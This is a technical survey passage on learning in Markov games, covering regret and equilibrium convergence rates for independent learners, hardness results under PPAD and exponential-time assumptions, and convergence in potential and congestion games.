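Yorulmaz and Basar reduce the CCE error to order log²A log T/T by carrying the adaptive step for matrix games over to every state and step. In round t, a player first computes the weighted advantage of each action over its own policy in the previous rounds,

$$u_j(a)=w_j\big(Q_j(a)-\langle Q_j,x_j\rangle\big),\qquad j<t,$$

where $Q_j$ comes from the slowly changing value estimates. It then adds these up, counts the latest advantage a second time as a forecast, and scales the result:

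$$R_t(a)=\frac{\eta}{w_t}\Big(\sum_{j<t}u_j(a)+\frac{w_t}{w_{t-1}}\,u_{t-1}(a)\Big).$$

The factor $w_t/w_{t-1}$ gives the forecast the weight of the current round. The player uses the matrix-game rule to compute the multiplier λ and its policy from $R_t$, so the effective step ηλ shrinks only at states where the player has done much better than every fixed action would have. Yorulmaz and Basar set η = 1/(24 H^{3/2} m) and α = 70 ln²A + 2 ln A + 2, where α is the constant in the matrix-game rule and is unrelated to α_t.

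The same update is an FTRL method that chooses a scaled policy λx, with λ between 0 and 1. Under the advantages u, the player's own policy always earns zero, and an alternative's payoff approaches zero as its scale does. Regret in this larger space therefore can't be negative, so a bound on the sum of the players' regrets again bounds each player's regret.

With two players, two actions and H = 2, the error bound falls below 2, the largest possible gain, only after about 6 million rounds. In simulations of nine random games of this size, with two states each, the error fell roughly in proportion to log T/T in every game.

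| Result | Equilibrium | Step size η | Error after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, plain update | Nash, two-player zero-sum | order $T^{-1/2}$ | order H^{7/2} $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, optimistic update | Nash, two-player zero-sum | order $T^{-1/6}$ | order $T^{-5/6}$ |
| Yang and Ma | Nash, two-player zero-sum | 1/(8H²) | 5120 H⁵ ln A/T |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, m players | CCE | – | order √(m−1) $T^{-3/4}$ |
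| Cai and colleagues | CE | – | order log²T/T |
| Mao and colleagues | CE | – | order $A^{2.5}$ log T/T |
| Yorulmaz and Basar | CCE | at most 1/(24 H^{3/2} m) | order H^{7/2} m log²A log T/T |

In 2025, Yorulmaz and Basar called constant regret in general-sum Markov games a challenging open problem. Several groups proved horizon-independent bounds for matrix games in 2026, which makes constant regret look more attainable, but those bounds would still have to hold under the weighting and the drift in the values.

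### When the current policies settle too

The results so far concern averages and mixtures of past policies. In two-player zero-sum Markov games, the current policies can also converge if the algorithm updates its value estimates more slowly than its policies. A mirror-descent learner with a forecast or an entropy bonus can approach the equilibrium of a fixed matrix game. In a Markov game, the equilibrium at each state moves whenever the value estimates for later states change, and the policies can track this equilibrium only if it moves slowly enough.

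One solution is to hold the value estimates fixed while solving for the policies. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) solve the matrix games at the last step to a chosen precision, fix the resulting values, then move back to the step before and repeat. Yang and Ma point out that this requires nested loops, separate tuning parameters for each layer, and a precision of about ε/H fixed in advance. A single loop that updates policies and values together is more convenient and closer to how practitioners train agents.

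Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues analysed such a loop in 2021. Each player runs optimistic mirror descent with squared distance at every state, while the value estimates are updated with shrinking weights. Under full feedback, the duality gap of the current policies falls like $T^{-1/2}$. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropy update with both a forecast and an entropy bonus, and also updates the values more slowly than the policies. The policies then converge at a linear rate to the equilibrium of the game with the bonus. Earlier work had proved linear rates for regularised policy gradients in single-agent problems. As in matrix games, getting close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game requires a small bonus weight τ, which slows convergence.

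Bandit feedback is harder because the players must estimate values from noisy samples while keeping the estimates steady enough to learn against. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the fastest of the known rates it compares. The players follow a single infinite trajectory in a discounted game, where a reward k steps ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. They see the states and their own actions and payoffs, but not each other's actions. With high probability, the duality gap falls like $t^{-1/4}$ at all rounds t simultaneously, up to logarithmic factors.

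Two earlier algorithms converge at a rate of $t^{-1/8}$. A third, by Yang Cai and colleagues in 2023, converges slightly slower than $t^{-1/9}$, but its guarantee covers all rounds. Halving the gap takes about 16 times as much data at the new rate, 256 times as much at $t^{-1/8}$, and more than 500 times as much at the slowest rate.

The 2023 algorithm used one value estimate both to average out the noise and to define the payoffs that the policies learn from. Averaging works better when it is fast, but the payoffs should change slowly. Zhang therefore uses a fast moving average of the observed payoffs and a second estimate, which defines the matrix games and moves towards the first in small capped steps. The second estimate changes only after the players have visited every state at least once since the last change, so that the game at a rarely visited state doesn't change between every two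 visits.

The moving average updates fastest, the policies more slowly and the value estimates slowest. The policies follow mirror descent, with the log barrier used both to penalize changes to the policy and as a bonus that keeps probabilities away from zero. Let θ be the weight of this bonus relative to the range of the payoffs. Apart from constants and factors of A, the step sizes are θ² for the moving average, θ³ for the policies and θ⁴ for the value estimates. At θ = 0.01, these are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸.

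The algorithm lowers the bonus gradually, and more slowly when the two value estimates disagree by a lot. The number of value updates needed to reduce the bonus's weight to τ grows like $\tau^{-4}$, and the duality gap is proportional to τ, so the gap falls like $t^{-1/4}$. Fiegel and colleagues showed that, in the special case of matrix games, no algorithm can guarantee a faster rate than $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability if the players don't see each other's actions. The dependence on t is therefore optimal up to logarithms.

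The guarantee requires that, whatever policies the two players use, the expected time to get from any state to any other stays below some finite number L. Even the simple two-step game, repeated from the start state, fails this condition, because players who always show heads never reach the closed state. V-learning doesn't need the condition because its bonus draws the players towards states they have rarely visited.

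## Can independent learners keep their own regret low in a Markov game?

V-learning and related algorithms extract an equilibrium from the history of play, but the players may receive little reward while generating that history. A harder goal is for each player to have low regret over the episodes it plays, using only its own feedback and no shared random seed. Average play would then be a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) without further processing.

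### Arbitrary opponents

In a matrix game, the entropy update has regret of order √T against any opponent. No algorithm can match this in Markov games. In results reviewed by Erez and colleagues, Yi Tian and colleagues (2021) and Qinghua Liu, Yuanhao Wang and Chi Jin (2022) proved that an opponent can force regret of order min(√(2^H T), T) on a learner who doesn't know the transition probabilities, even in zero-sum games where the opponent's policies depend only on the current state. With H = 20, 2^H is about a million, so regret can grow in proportion to T for roughly the first million episodes. After 100 million episodes it can still be about 0.1 per episode, ignoring constants.

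An opponent that switches between state-only policies from one episode to the next behaves like an opponent with a hidden memory. In the two-step example from the first section, player 2 played "always 1" or "always 2", and player 1 could tell which only by remembering its first reward. With more steps, the learner may have to combine information from many earlier steps.

Computation is also a barrier. Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu showed in 2020 that computing a best response to an adversarial opponent is at least as hard as learning parities with noise. That problem is to find a hidden subset of bit positions from random bit strings, each labelled with the parity of its bits in those positions, when some labels are wrong. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm solves this problem.

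A learner can do better if it accepts a weaker benchmark or gets more information. In zero-sum games, Tian and colleagues achieve regret of order T^(2/3) against the minimax value, which is the payoff the learner could guarantee against any opponent. A learner can meet this benchmark without exploiting a weak opponent.

The other option is for opponents to reveal their policies after each episode. The learner can then evaluate all its own policies against the revealed ones, as if each policy were an action in a matrix game under full feedback. DORIS, an algorithm by Wenhao Zhan and colleagues (2022), runs mirror descent over whole policies this way and has low regret against arbitrary opponents in general-sum games. But its computing time grows with the number of policies it considers, which is usually exponential in the number of states.

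### Self-play and the length of the policies' path

Players who all run the same algorithm aren't trying to increase each other's regret, and in two-player zero-sum games this is enough for low regret. If the duality gap of the current policies is at most c/√t in episode t, a player loses at most that much compared with its best response, so its regret over T episodes is at most 2c√T. The bound also holds when the player is compared with policies that use memory, because memory gives no advantage against a single state-only policy. The algorithm that Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues analysed in 2021 converges at this rate under full feedback. Erez and colleagues note that when players see only their own trajectories and every state is reachable, the algorithm's convergence rate in that setting implies regret of order T^(7/8).

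In general-sum games the current policies need not converge, so Erez and colleagues bound how far they travel instead. Every player runs an algorithm for low swap regret at each state, with one optimistic mirror-descent learner per action. The learners use the log barrier as the regulariser and keep every action's probability above a floor f. The step size is constant:

$$\eta=\frac{1}{96H^2m\sqrt{SA}}.$$

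For two players with two actions, three states and H = 2, it is about 0.0005.

The 2022 version of the paper states that each player's swap regret against alternatives that depend only on the state is at most order mH³√S A²T^(3/4), up to logarithms. The regret added by drifting visitation weights grows with the largest divergence and with the path length, which is the sum of all the players' policy movements. The floor f limits the log barrier's divergence to order 1/f.

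Erez and colleagues bound the path length using the negative movement term in the regret bound of an optimistic learner. Swap regret is never negative, so the positive terms in that bound limit the sum of squared movements over all episodes to at most 768SA³m ln(1/f). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the path length is then of order √T. The drift adds regret of order √T/f, and the floor f adds regret of order fT because it forces players to choose bad actions. Setting f in proportion to T^(−1/4) makes both terms of order T^(3/4).

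This theorem is not a reliable guarantee for general Markov games. In *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar cite a 2025 version of the paper and describe its sublinear guarantee as limited to games where players affect each other's losses but not each other's transitions. They also say it is an open question whether independent learners can reach low regret in polynomial time against policies that depend only on the current state.

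The path-length bound is implausibly strong, because it would make every problem in PPAD solvable in polynomial time. When the algorithm runs on a general-sum matrix game with a fixed floor f, the bound on squared movement doesn't grow with T, so a long enough run must contain a long stretch in which the policies barely move. Each player faces nearly constant opponents during that stretch, and has low regret over the stretch alone because the floor keeps all divergences bounded. The policies there are therefore close to a Nash equilibrium, up to a small error from the floor. The run needs only a polynomial number of rounds, so the algorithm would find approximate Nash equilibria in polynomial time, and finding them is PPAD-hard.

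The floor on action probabilities seems to cause the error. The argument requires swap regret to be non-negative, but the learners' regret bound covers only alternatives that respect the floor, which excludes always playing one action. Correcting for this adds a term of order fT to the squared movements, and the regret from drifting weights then grows at least in proportion to T. The earlier result for games in which each player controls its own chain appears unaffected. The weights don't drift in those games, so a floor of 1/T is allowed, and it adds only a constant.

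### A different step size for each step of the episode

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) propose a layered algorithm that bounds the drift directly. At each state, a player keeps a policy x, which it plays, and a second policy y, which absorbs the observed payoffs. With $Q_t$ for the Q-values at that state in episode t, the updates are

$$x_t=\arg\max_x\big\{\eta_h\langle Q_{t-1},x\rangle-D(x,y_{t-1})\big\},\qquad
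y_t=\arg\max_x\big\{\eta_h\langle Q_t,x\rangle-D(x,y_{t-1})\big\}.$$

The players start with y uniform and all Q-values at zero. D is the bounded divergence of the smoothed entropy with λ = 1/A, so the algorithm needs no floor. The step size depends on the step h of the episode:

$$\eta_h=\eta_0\,T^{-\alpha_h},\qquad \alpha_h=\frac{3(H-h)+1}{3H+1},$$

where η₀ is a constant between 0 and 1. Policies at early steps move slowest. With H = 5, a million episodes and η₀ = 1, the five step sizes are 0.000013, 0.00018, 0.0024, 0.032 and 0.42, each about 13 times the one before.

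This order works because the probability of reaching a state at step h depends only on what the opponents do before step h. The weights at the last step drift only as fast as the slower policies at earlier steps, while the last step's policy can adapt quickly. The first step has no drift because every episode starts in the same state.

Leaving out constants and factors of H, m and ln A, the proof bounds the regret that arises at step h by

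$$\frac1{\eta_h}+T\,\frac{\eta_1+\dots+\eta_{h-1}}{\eta_h}+\eta_h\,\eta_H^2\,T .$$

The term 1/η_h is the usual regret from starting far from the best action. The middle term is the regret from drifting weights. The last term sums the squared forecast errors, which depend on the largest step size, η_H, because Q-values change as fast as the fastest-changing policies.

The exponents follow from balancing these costs. Suppose we want all of them to be at most of order T^(1−δ). At the first step, the starting cost requires η₁ to be at least T^(δ−1). The drift requires each step size to be at least T^δ times the previous one. The forecast errors at the last step require η_H to be at most T^(−δ/3). Going from η₁ to η_H takes H − 1 increases, so the largest possible δ satisfies

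$$(\delta-1)+(H-1)\delta=-\frac{\delta}{3},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \delta=\frac{3}{3H+1}.$$

Average play is therefore a CCE with an error of at most C T^(−3/(3H+1)), where

$$C=\frac{2H\ln(A+1)}{\eta_0}+12mH^3\ln(A+1)+\eta_0H^3+144\,\eta_0^3m^2H^7 .$$

The regret guarantee also holds against alternative policies that depend on history. The opponents play state-only policies within each episode, so a player's Q-values depend only on the current state. The proof can therefore weight each history separately. The weights at each step still add up to 1, and their total drift has the same bound as before. The bound on the divergence holds whatever the alternative policy chooses after each history.

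The table shows how the bound depends on H. The last column gives the number of episodes before the bound falls below H, the most a player could gain. It is for two players with two actions each and uses the η₀ that makes C smallest.

| H | Error falls like | Factor by which episodes must grow to halve the error | Episodes until the bound is below H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−3/4) | 2.5 | 150 |
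| 2 | T^(−3/7) | 5 | 120,000 |
| 5 | T^(−3/16) | 40 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | T^(−3/31) | 1,290 | 10³⁶ |

When H = 1, the game is a matrix game, and the rate matches the one Syrgkanis and colleagues proved in 2015. Newer methods for matrix games, such as Soleymani and Piliouras's, reach an error of order 1/T.

Better forecasts would help little in longer games, though. Without a forecast, the last term in the balancing calculation becomes η_h T and δ falls to 1/(H+1). With perfect forecasts, that term would vanish and δ would be 1/H. The layered algorithm's δ is between the two, at 1/(H + ⅓). For H = 10, δ is 0.091 without a forecast, 0.097 for the layered algorithm and 0.1 with perfect forecasts. The slow rate comes almost entirely from requiring each step to learn much faster than the one before it, so a substantially faster algorithm would need a better way to control the drift.

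### Learning from trajectories, and discounted games

With partial feedback, each player in the layered algorithm sees only the states it visits and its own actions and payoffs. The players hold their policies fixed for a block of B episodes, estimate the Q-value of each action in each state by averaging the payoffs that followed it, and make one update per block. They also keep a small minimum probability on every action. The theorem assumes that under all policies with this minimum, every state is visited at its step with at least a fixed probability κ.

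As the number of blocks grows, the error falls at the same rate as before, but sampling multiplies the number of episodes by a polynomial factor that can be very large. For two players with two actions, H = 2, κ = 0.05 and an error of 0.1, the theorem requires blocks of more than 10¹¹ episodes.

The algorithm does much better in simulations. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar ran it on four small games, including a routing game and a three-player public-goods game. They used 1,000 episodes with full feedback and 1,000 blocks of 500 episodes with partial feedback. The largest gain from deviating fell in all four games under both kinds of feedback. The partial-feedback runs used the same visit probability of 0.05, so the theorem's block length is clearly longer than such games need. The main experiments don't compare the layered step sizes with a single step size for all h, so they give no evidence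 that layering is necessary in practice.

In a game with discount factor γ, play may go on forever, but the distant future matters little, so the players learn only the first L steps and play uniformly afterwards. Ignoring the later steps costs at most γ^L/(1−γ). To keep this below ε/2, L must be about ln(2/((1−γ)ε))/ln(1/γ), which grows only logarithmically as ε shrinks. Substituting L for H in the finite-horizon bound gives a number of episodes of the form

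$$\Big(\frac{\text{polynomial in } m,\ \ln A,\ \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{O(\ln(1/\varepsilon))}$$

for any fixed γ. Such growth is called quasi-polynomial. It is faster than any power of 1/ε but slower than an exponential.

The word describes growth rates, not practicality. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, L is 51, and for two players with two actions the bound requires more than 10⁴⁰⁰ episodes.

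The policies in this construction depend on the time step, although the game's rules don't. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang showed in 2022 that finding a CCE made of policies that ignore the time step is PPAD-hard in discounted general-sum games.

### Why no fast algorithm exists for alternatives with memory

Foster and colleagues prove three theorems about regret against alternative policies with memory. All three hold even if a central algorithm chooses every player's policies, as long as the players randomise independently within each episode.

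1. If PPAD ≠ P, no polynomial-time algorithm can take the description of a two-player Markov game and output a sequence of state-only policies that gives each player sublinear regret.
2. If the players may use policies with memory, the same is true for three-player games, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can't solve all problems in PPAD.
3. If the algorithm has to learn the game by playing it, it needs a number of episodes exponential in the number of players m. This theorem needs no assumption about computation.

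The third theorem differs from the result for matrix games, where standard no-regret algorithms need only polynomially many queries in m. The theorem doesn't rule out learning with few players, because an algorithm can then estimate all the game's parameters from a moderate number of episodes.

The two-player theorem is proved by a reduction from finding Nash equilibria. The proof starts with a two-player matrix game M whose equilibrium is hard to find. It then builds a Markov game in which the players play M at each of H steps for 1/H of the usual payoff, and each player can infer the opponent's past actions. Suppose an algorithm outputs T policies for each player whose average play is an ε-CCE. In this simplified game, the players' t-th policies together specify a pair of mixed strategies (x, y) for M at every step h.

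Player 1 could instead use player 2's actions to learn which t the random draw selected. It starts with equal weight on all T policies. After each step, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that policy gave to player 2's action. It then predicts player 2's next action with the weighted average of the policies and plays a best response.

This is the entropy update with η = 1 and log-probabilities as payoffs. By the same telescoping argument as in the single-learner proof, the total KL error of the predictions is at most ln T. By Pinsker's inequality, player 1 loses at most √(2 ln T/H) on average compared with a best response to player 2's actual strategy. For a million policies and H = 2,800, this bound is about 0.1.

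In an ε-CCE, player 1 can't gain more than ε from this alternative, and neither can player 2 from the corresponding one. So averaged over all t and h, each player's strategy is nearly a best response to the other's. At least one of the TH pairs (x, y) must then be an approximate Nash equilibrium of M, which can be found by checking all of them. A polynomial-time algorithm for producing the policies would therefore give a polynomial-time method for computing approximate Nash equilibria.

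Policies with memory complicate the argument, because players can sustain other behaviour by threatening to punish deviations later. Foster and colleagues deal with this by using "anti-folk theorems", game theory results showing that such threats don't make equilibria easy to compute. Their construction uses a third player.

The reduction assumes that the players randomise independently. With a shared random seed and a known game, they could compute a CCE by working backwards from the last step and play it in every episode, and no player would have any expected regret. The reduction also needs an alternative with memory to identify the policy in use, so it leaves open whether players can have low regret against state-only alternatives. It applies to the policies that V-learning plays while it learns, so those policies can't have low regret in every game if PPAD ≠ P.

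The layered algorithm is consistent with these theorems because it needs on the order of (C/ε)^(H+⅓) episodes, so ln T is larger than H and the bound √(2 ln T/H) exceeds 1. If player 1 uses the alternative, they then have too few steps to work out which policy is in use.

### What the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis changes

Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar extend the hardness result to discounted games. They show that for every fixed rational discount factor and every polynomial limit on the number of policies, there is an inverse-polynomial accuracy that no polynomial-time algorithm can always reach. This suggests that quasi-polynomial time is about the best one can hope for. The proof relies on a stronger assumption than PPAD ≠ P.

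The reason is the discounting. The reduction embeds an H-step game in a discounted one, which shrinks rewards at step H by a factor of γ^(H−1). This factor stays above an inverse polynomial only if H is at most of order ln n, where n is the number of actions in the matrix game. With so few steps, the reduction can find Nash equilibria only up to a constant error. Finding such approximate equilibria is probably not PPAD-hard for two players, because a known algorithm does it in time n^(O(log n)).

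Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, explains how a stronger assumption, called "ETH for PPAD", closes this gap. The assumption concerns EndOfALine, the problem that defines the class PPAD. Its input is a pair of circuits, S and P, that describe a graph with exponentially many nodes, each labeled by a string of bits. S gives each node's successor and P its predecessor. The all-zeros string has a successor but no predecessor, so it begins a path. That path must end somewhere, and the task is to find any endpoint of a path other than the all-zeros string. Under ETH for PPAD, this takes nearly exponential time in the size of the circuits. It follows that finding a Nash equilibrium of an n × n game up to some constant error takes time n^(log^(1−o(1)) n), which nearly matches the known algorithm.

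Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar state the assumption as a running time of at least 2^(Ω(n)), meaning 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses the same form. An algorithm from October 2026 makes this form untenable.

The algorithm solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-variable clauses can be true. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) held that this takes time 2^(cn) for n variables. Lance Fortnow describes the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm, which comes with a computer-checked proof, takes time

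$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than n.

EndOfALine translates into 3-SAT with little growth in size. A string x is a solution if P(S(x)) ≠ x, or if S(P(x)) ≠ x and x is not all zeros. The formula has one variable for each bit of x and one for each gate in the four circuit evaluations S(x), P(S(x)), P(x) and S(P(x)). A few short clauses per gate force its variable to equal the gate's output. This is the Tseitin encoding, which Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) use in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* to turn general formulas into 3-SAT with only linear growth. Comparing the outputs with x adds linearly many more clauses.

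The formula therefore has O(n) variables, where n is the number of gates in S and P. It is always satisfiable, because a solution always exists. We can find one by fixing the variables one at a time and running the 3-SAT algorithm after each choice to check that the rest can still be satisfied. This takes 2^(o(n)) time in total, which contradicts the 2^(Ω(n)) form of the assumption.

If n counts the bits needed to describe the circuits, the 2^(Ω(n)) form fails even without the new algorithm. Naming a gate takes about log₂ n bits, so an n-bit description has room for only about n/log n input bits, and trying all inputs takes time 2^(O(n/log n)).

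Rubinstein states the original, weaker assumption as 2^(Ω̃(n)), where the tilde means that it ignores factors of log n in the exponent. The new algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of about √(log n)/log log n, which the original form allows. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), who build on Rubinstein's bound in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, note in a footnote that the new 3-SAT results don't directly contradict the original form.

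Rubinstein's bound on Nash equilibria can rest on an even weaker assumption. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), it holds unless EndOfALine has an algorithm that runs in time 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) for some constant δ > 0. The 3-SAT algorithm doesn't provide one, since its exponent is larger than n^(1−δ) for every such δ once n is large.

The lower bound for discounted games can therefore be repaired by replacing ETH for PPAD with its original form. The proof uses this assumption only to invoke Rubinstein's bound, so the rest of the argument stays the same.

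Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt formulated in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n^(1−δ))) for any constant δ > 0. If the hypothesis is false, the translation above gives an equally fast algorithm for EndOfALine, and we lose the evidence for Rubinstein's bound. But EndOfALine could be much easier than 3-SAT, so the hypothesis could be true even if EndOfALine has a fast algorithm. It therefore can't replace ETH for PPAD as the basis for the discounted lower bound.

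The theorems of Foster and colleagues don't depend on any of these exponents. Two of the theorems assume only that some problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time algorithm, deterministic or randomised, and the 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial. The theorem about unknown games holds even if these assumptions are false.

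## What changes when the players' interests are aligned?

In general-sum games, low regret guarantees at most a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), and the players' current policies may never converge. Players whose interests are aligned can aim for an approximate Nash equilibrium, because a single function measures every player's progress.

### One function for all players

A game is a potential game if there is a function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one player alone changes its action, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named this class in 1996. If all players receive the same reward, that reward can serve as Φ.

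Congestion games are the other standard example. Each driver picks a route, and the travel time on a route depends on how many drivers use it. The potential is the sum, over all routes, of the travel time with one driver, with two drivers, and so on up to the number of drivers on that route. A driver who switches routes changes this sum by exactly the change in their own travel time. Each driver's payoff is the negative of their travel time, so a switch that raises a driver's payoff lowers the potential.

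Matching pennies has no potential function Φ. The loser can always gain 1 by turning over their coin, and four such switches return the players to where they started, so Φ would have to rise by 4 and also end at its original value, which is impossible.

In a potential game, players who take turns improving their own payoffs must eventually stop at a pure Nash equilibrium, because every switch raises the potential Φ, which has finitely many values.

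*When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) extends the definition of a potential game to Markov games. Φ assigns a number to every product policy, and when one player changes its policy, its value changes by the same amount as Φ. A Markov game can fail to meet this definition even if every state is a potential game. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails in the start state, where neither earns a reward. If their choices match, the game moves to a state that rewards player 1, and otherwise it moves to one that rewards player 2. No reward depends on an action, so each state is trivially a potential game, but the whole game is matching pennies, which is not a potential game.

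Researchers usually measure progress in these games by Nash regret, which is the most any single player could gain in each round by deviating from the current policies, averaged over the T rounds. The best alternative may differ from round to round, so Nash regret is much stricter than external regret. In the four-round cycle of matching pennies from the first section, external regret is zero, but the loser could gain 1 in every round, so Nash regret is 1. If Nash regret is at most ε, at least one of the T joint policies is an ε-Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one.

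### Two drivers who overshoot

Each player's improvement raises Φ if the others stand still. If they all move at once, Φ can fall.

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study two drivers who each choose one of two routes. A route costs a driver ½ if they have it to themselves and 1 if they share it. If the payoff is 1 minus the cost, each driver earns ½ when they take different routes and 0 when they take the same one.

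If each driver takes route 1 with probability 0.8, route 1 costs a driver 0.9 on average and route 2 costs 0.6. The entropy update multiplies the odds of route 1, now 4 to 1, by $e^{-0.3\eta}$. In general, if both drivers use route 1 with probability x, the log-odds of route 1 fall by η(x − ½) per update.

| Updates | Route 1, η = 1 | Average payoff | Route 1, η = 10 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
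| 0 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.189 | 0.17 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.211 | 0.85 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.226 | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 0.124 |

With η = 1, each driver's probability of choosing either route approaches ½, and their payoff rises with every update. With η = 10, both drivers shift so much probability away from the crowded route that the other one becomes crowded. If just one driver had made the first large update, the payoff would have risen from 0.16 to 0.35.

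Near x = ½, each update multiplies the log-odds by 1 − η/4. The drivers therefore overshoot ½ when η exceeds 4 and move away from it when η exceeds 8.

The limit on η gets tighter with more drivers, because they all react to the same crowding and their corrections add up. If m drivers have the same policy and each extra driver on a route adds ½ to its cost, the factor is 1 − η(m−1)/4, so η must stay below 8/(m−1), which is 0.08 for 101 drivers.

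Some of this is due to the scale of the costs, which also grow with m in this example. If the cost of a route is instead its load divided by m, so that it never exceeds 1, the limit on η falls only from 8 for two drivers towards 4 as the number of drivers grows. The theorems below require steps that shrink with m even when Φ stays in a fixed range. The proofs rely on this condition, but the example doesn't show that the learners need it.

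### Cycles and chaos

Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that with η = 10 and identical starting policies, the two drivers end up alternating forever between two policies, about 0.145 and 0.855, from almost every start. In a second game, one route's cost is 40% higher than the other's and η = 40. This game has a cycle of length three, so by a theorem of Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke it is chaotic by one standard definition: it has cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points from which the policies never settle into any cycle.

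Both proofs require the two drivers to start from the same policy, which reduces the game to one changing number. In the game with equal routes, if the policies differ at all, the gap between the drivers' log-odds grows with every update, whatever η is. Once the drivers prefer different routes, each update strengthens both preferences. Starting from 0.80 and 0.79 with η = 10, the drivers are on separate routes, the best outcome, with probability above 0.99 after six updates. The results therefore show a risk for identical learners with large steps, but are less informative about learners that differ.

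A small change to the update also removes the cycles. Instead of multiplying a probability by $e^{-\eta\,\text{cost}}$, a player can multiply it by 1 − ε·cost, with ε small enough to keep this factor positive. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that in every congestion game the expected potential improves with every update until the policies stop changing, even if players use different values of ε. In the two-route game with ε just below 1, the multipliers at x = 0.8 are about 0.1 and 0.4, and one update brings x almost exactly to ½. These multipliers differ by a factor of about 4, while the exponential rule with η = 10 gave a factor of 20 for the same costs.

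### How fast do small steps converge?

The first guarantees for Markov potential games were for projected gradient ascent, which is the squared-distance update with each player's gradient in place of its Q-values. The gradient at each state is scaled by how often the players visit it, so learning is slow at rarely visited states. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022), by Ding and colleagues, drops this visitation factor and uses the Q-values. The number of updates needed to reach Nash regret ε is of order 1/ε², and the bound grows linearly with the number of players. The paper gives two choices of constant step size, each with its own bound.

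For the entropy update, Roy Fox and colleagues proved in 2022 that the current policies converge to a Nash equilibrium with a constant step size, but gave no rate. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves a rate of order 1/ε under a suboptimality gap, roughly meaning that a player's best action stays clearly better than its next-best one. The rate holds only after some unknown number of updates.

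*Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that even a single learner using the entropy update with the usual step size, η = 1/H, needs on the order of H² log A/ε iterations in the worst case. This result assumes exact values and a uniform start.

Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, compare the two regularisers in discounted games. They assume that Φ is the expected discounted sum of some function of the state and joint action, whose size is at most φ. Their step sizes are

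$$\eta=\frac{1-\gamma}{4\varphi\sum_i A_i}\ \text{ for squared distance},\qquad \eta=\frac{1-\gamma}{2\varphi\sqrt m}\ \text{ for negative entropy},$$

where $A_i$ is player i's number of actions. With 100 players, ten actions each, φ = 1 and γ = 0.9, these are 0.000025 and 0.005. Both updates need of order 1/ε² iterations, but the bound grows like √m for entropy and like m for squared distance.

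### Why √m is enough

The argument is easiest to follow in a game with one state. Let Φ lie between 0 and φ, and let $\pi_i$ and $\pi'_i$ be player i's current and next policies.

The entropy update says that $\ln(\pi'_i/\pi_i)=\eta Q_i-\ln Z_i$ for every action. Average this under $\pi'_i$ and under $\pi_i$, and subtract:

$$\langle Q_i,\pi'_i-\pi_i\rangle=\frac{D(\pi'_i,\pi_i)+D(\pi_i,\pi'_i)}{\eta}.$$

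The left side is how much Φ would rise if player i moved alone. It is never negative, so a player moving alone can use any step size.

Suppose the players switch from their old policies to their new ones one at a time. The total change in Φ is then the sum of the m individual changes. When player i switches, the players before it have already moved, so its contribution differs from the expression above. The difference is at most 2φ times the distance that the earlier players' joint play has moved times the distance that player i moves, where distance is total variation, or half the sum of the absolute changes in probability.

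Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(D/2). For players who randomise independently, KL divergences add up. So with $K_i=D(\pi'_i,\pi_i)$ and $K=\sum_i K_i$, the earlier players' joint play has moved by at most √(K/2), and player i's error is at most $\varphi\sqrt{K K_i}$. The sum of $\sqrt{K_i}$ over m players is at most $\sqrt{mK}$, which makes the total error at most $\varphi\sqrt m\,K$. Hence

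$$\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)\ \ge\ \Big(\frac1\eta-\varphi\sqrt m\Big)K+\frac1\eta\sum_{i=1}^m D(\pi_i,\pi'_i).$$

If η is at most 1/(φ√m), the first term can't be negative and Φ rises. In the two-driver game φ is ½, so the condition is η ≤ 1.41, well below the value of 8 at which the drivers become unstable.

The √m comes from adding KL divergences. The proof for squared distance instead adds the players' movements one by one, and its error term grows with the total number of actions across all players.

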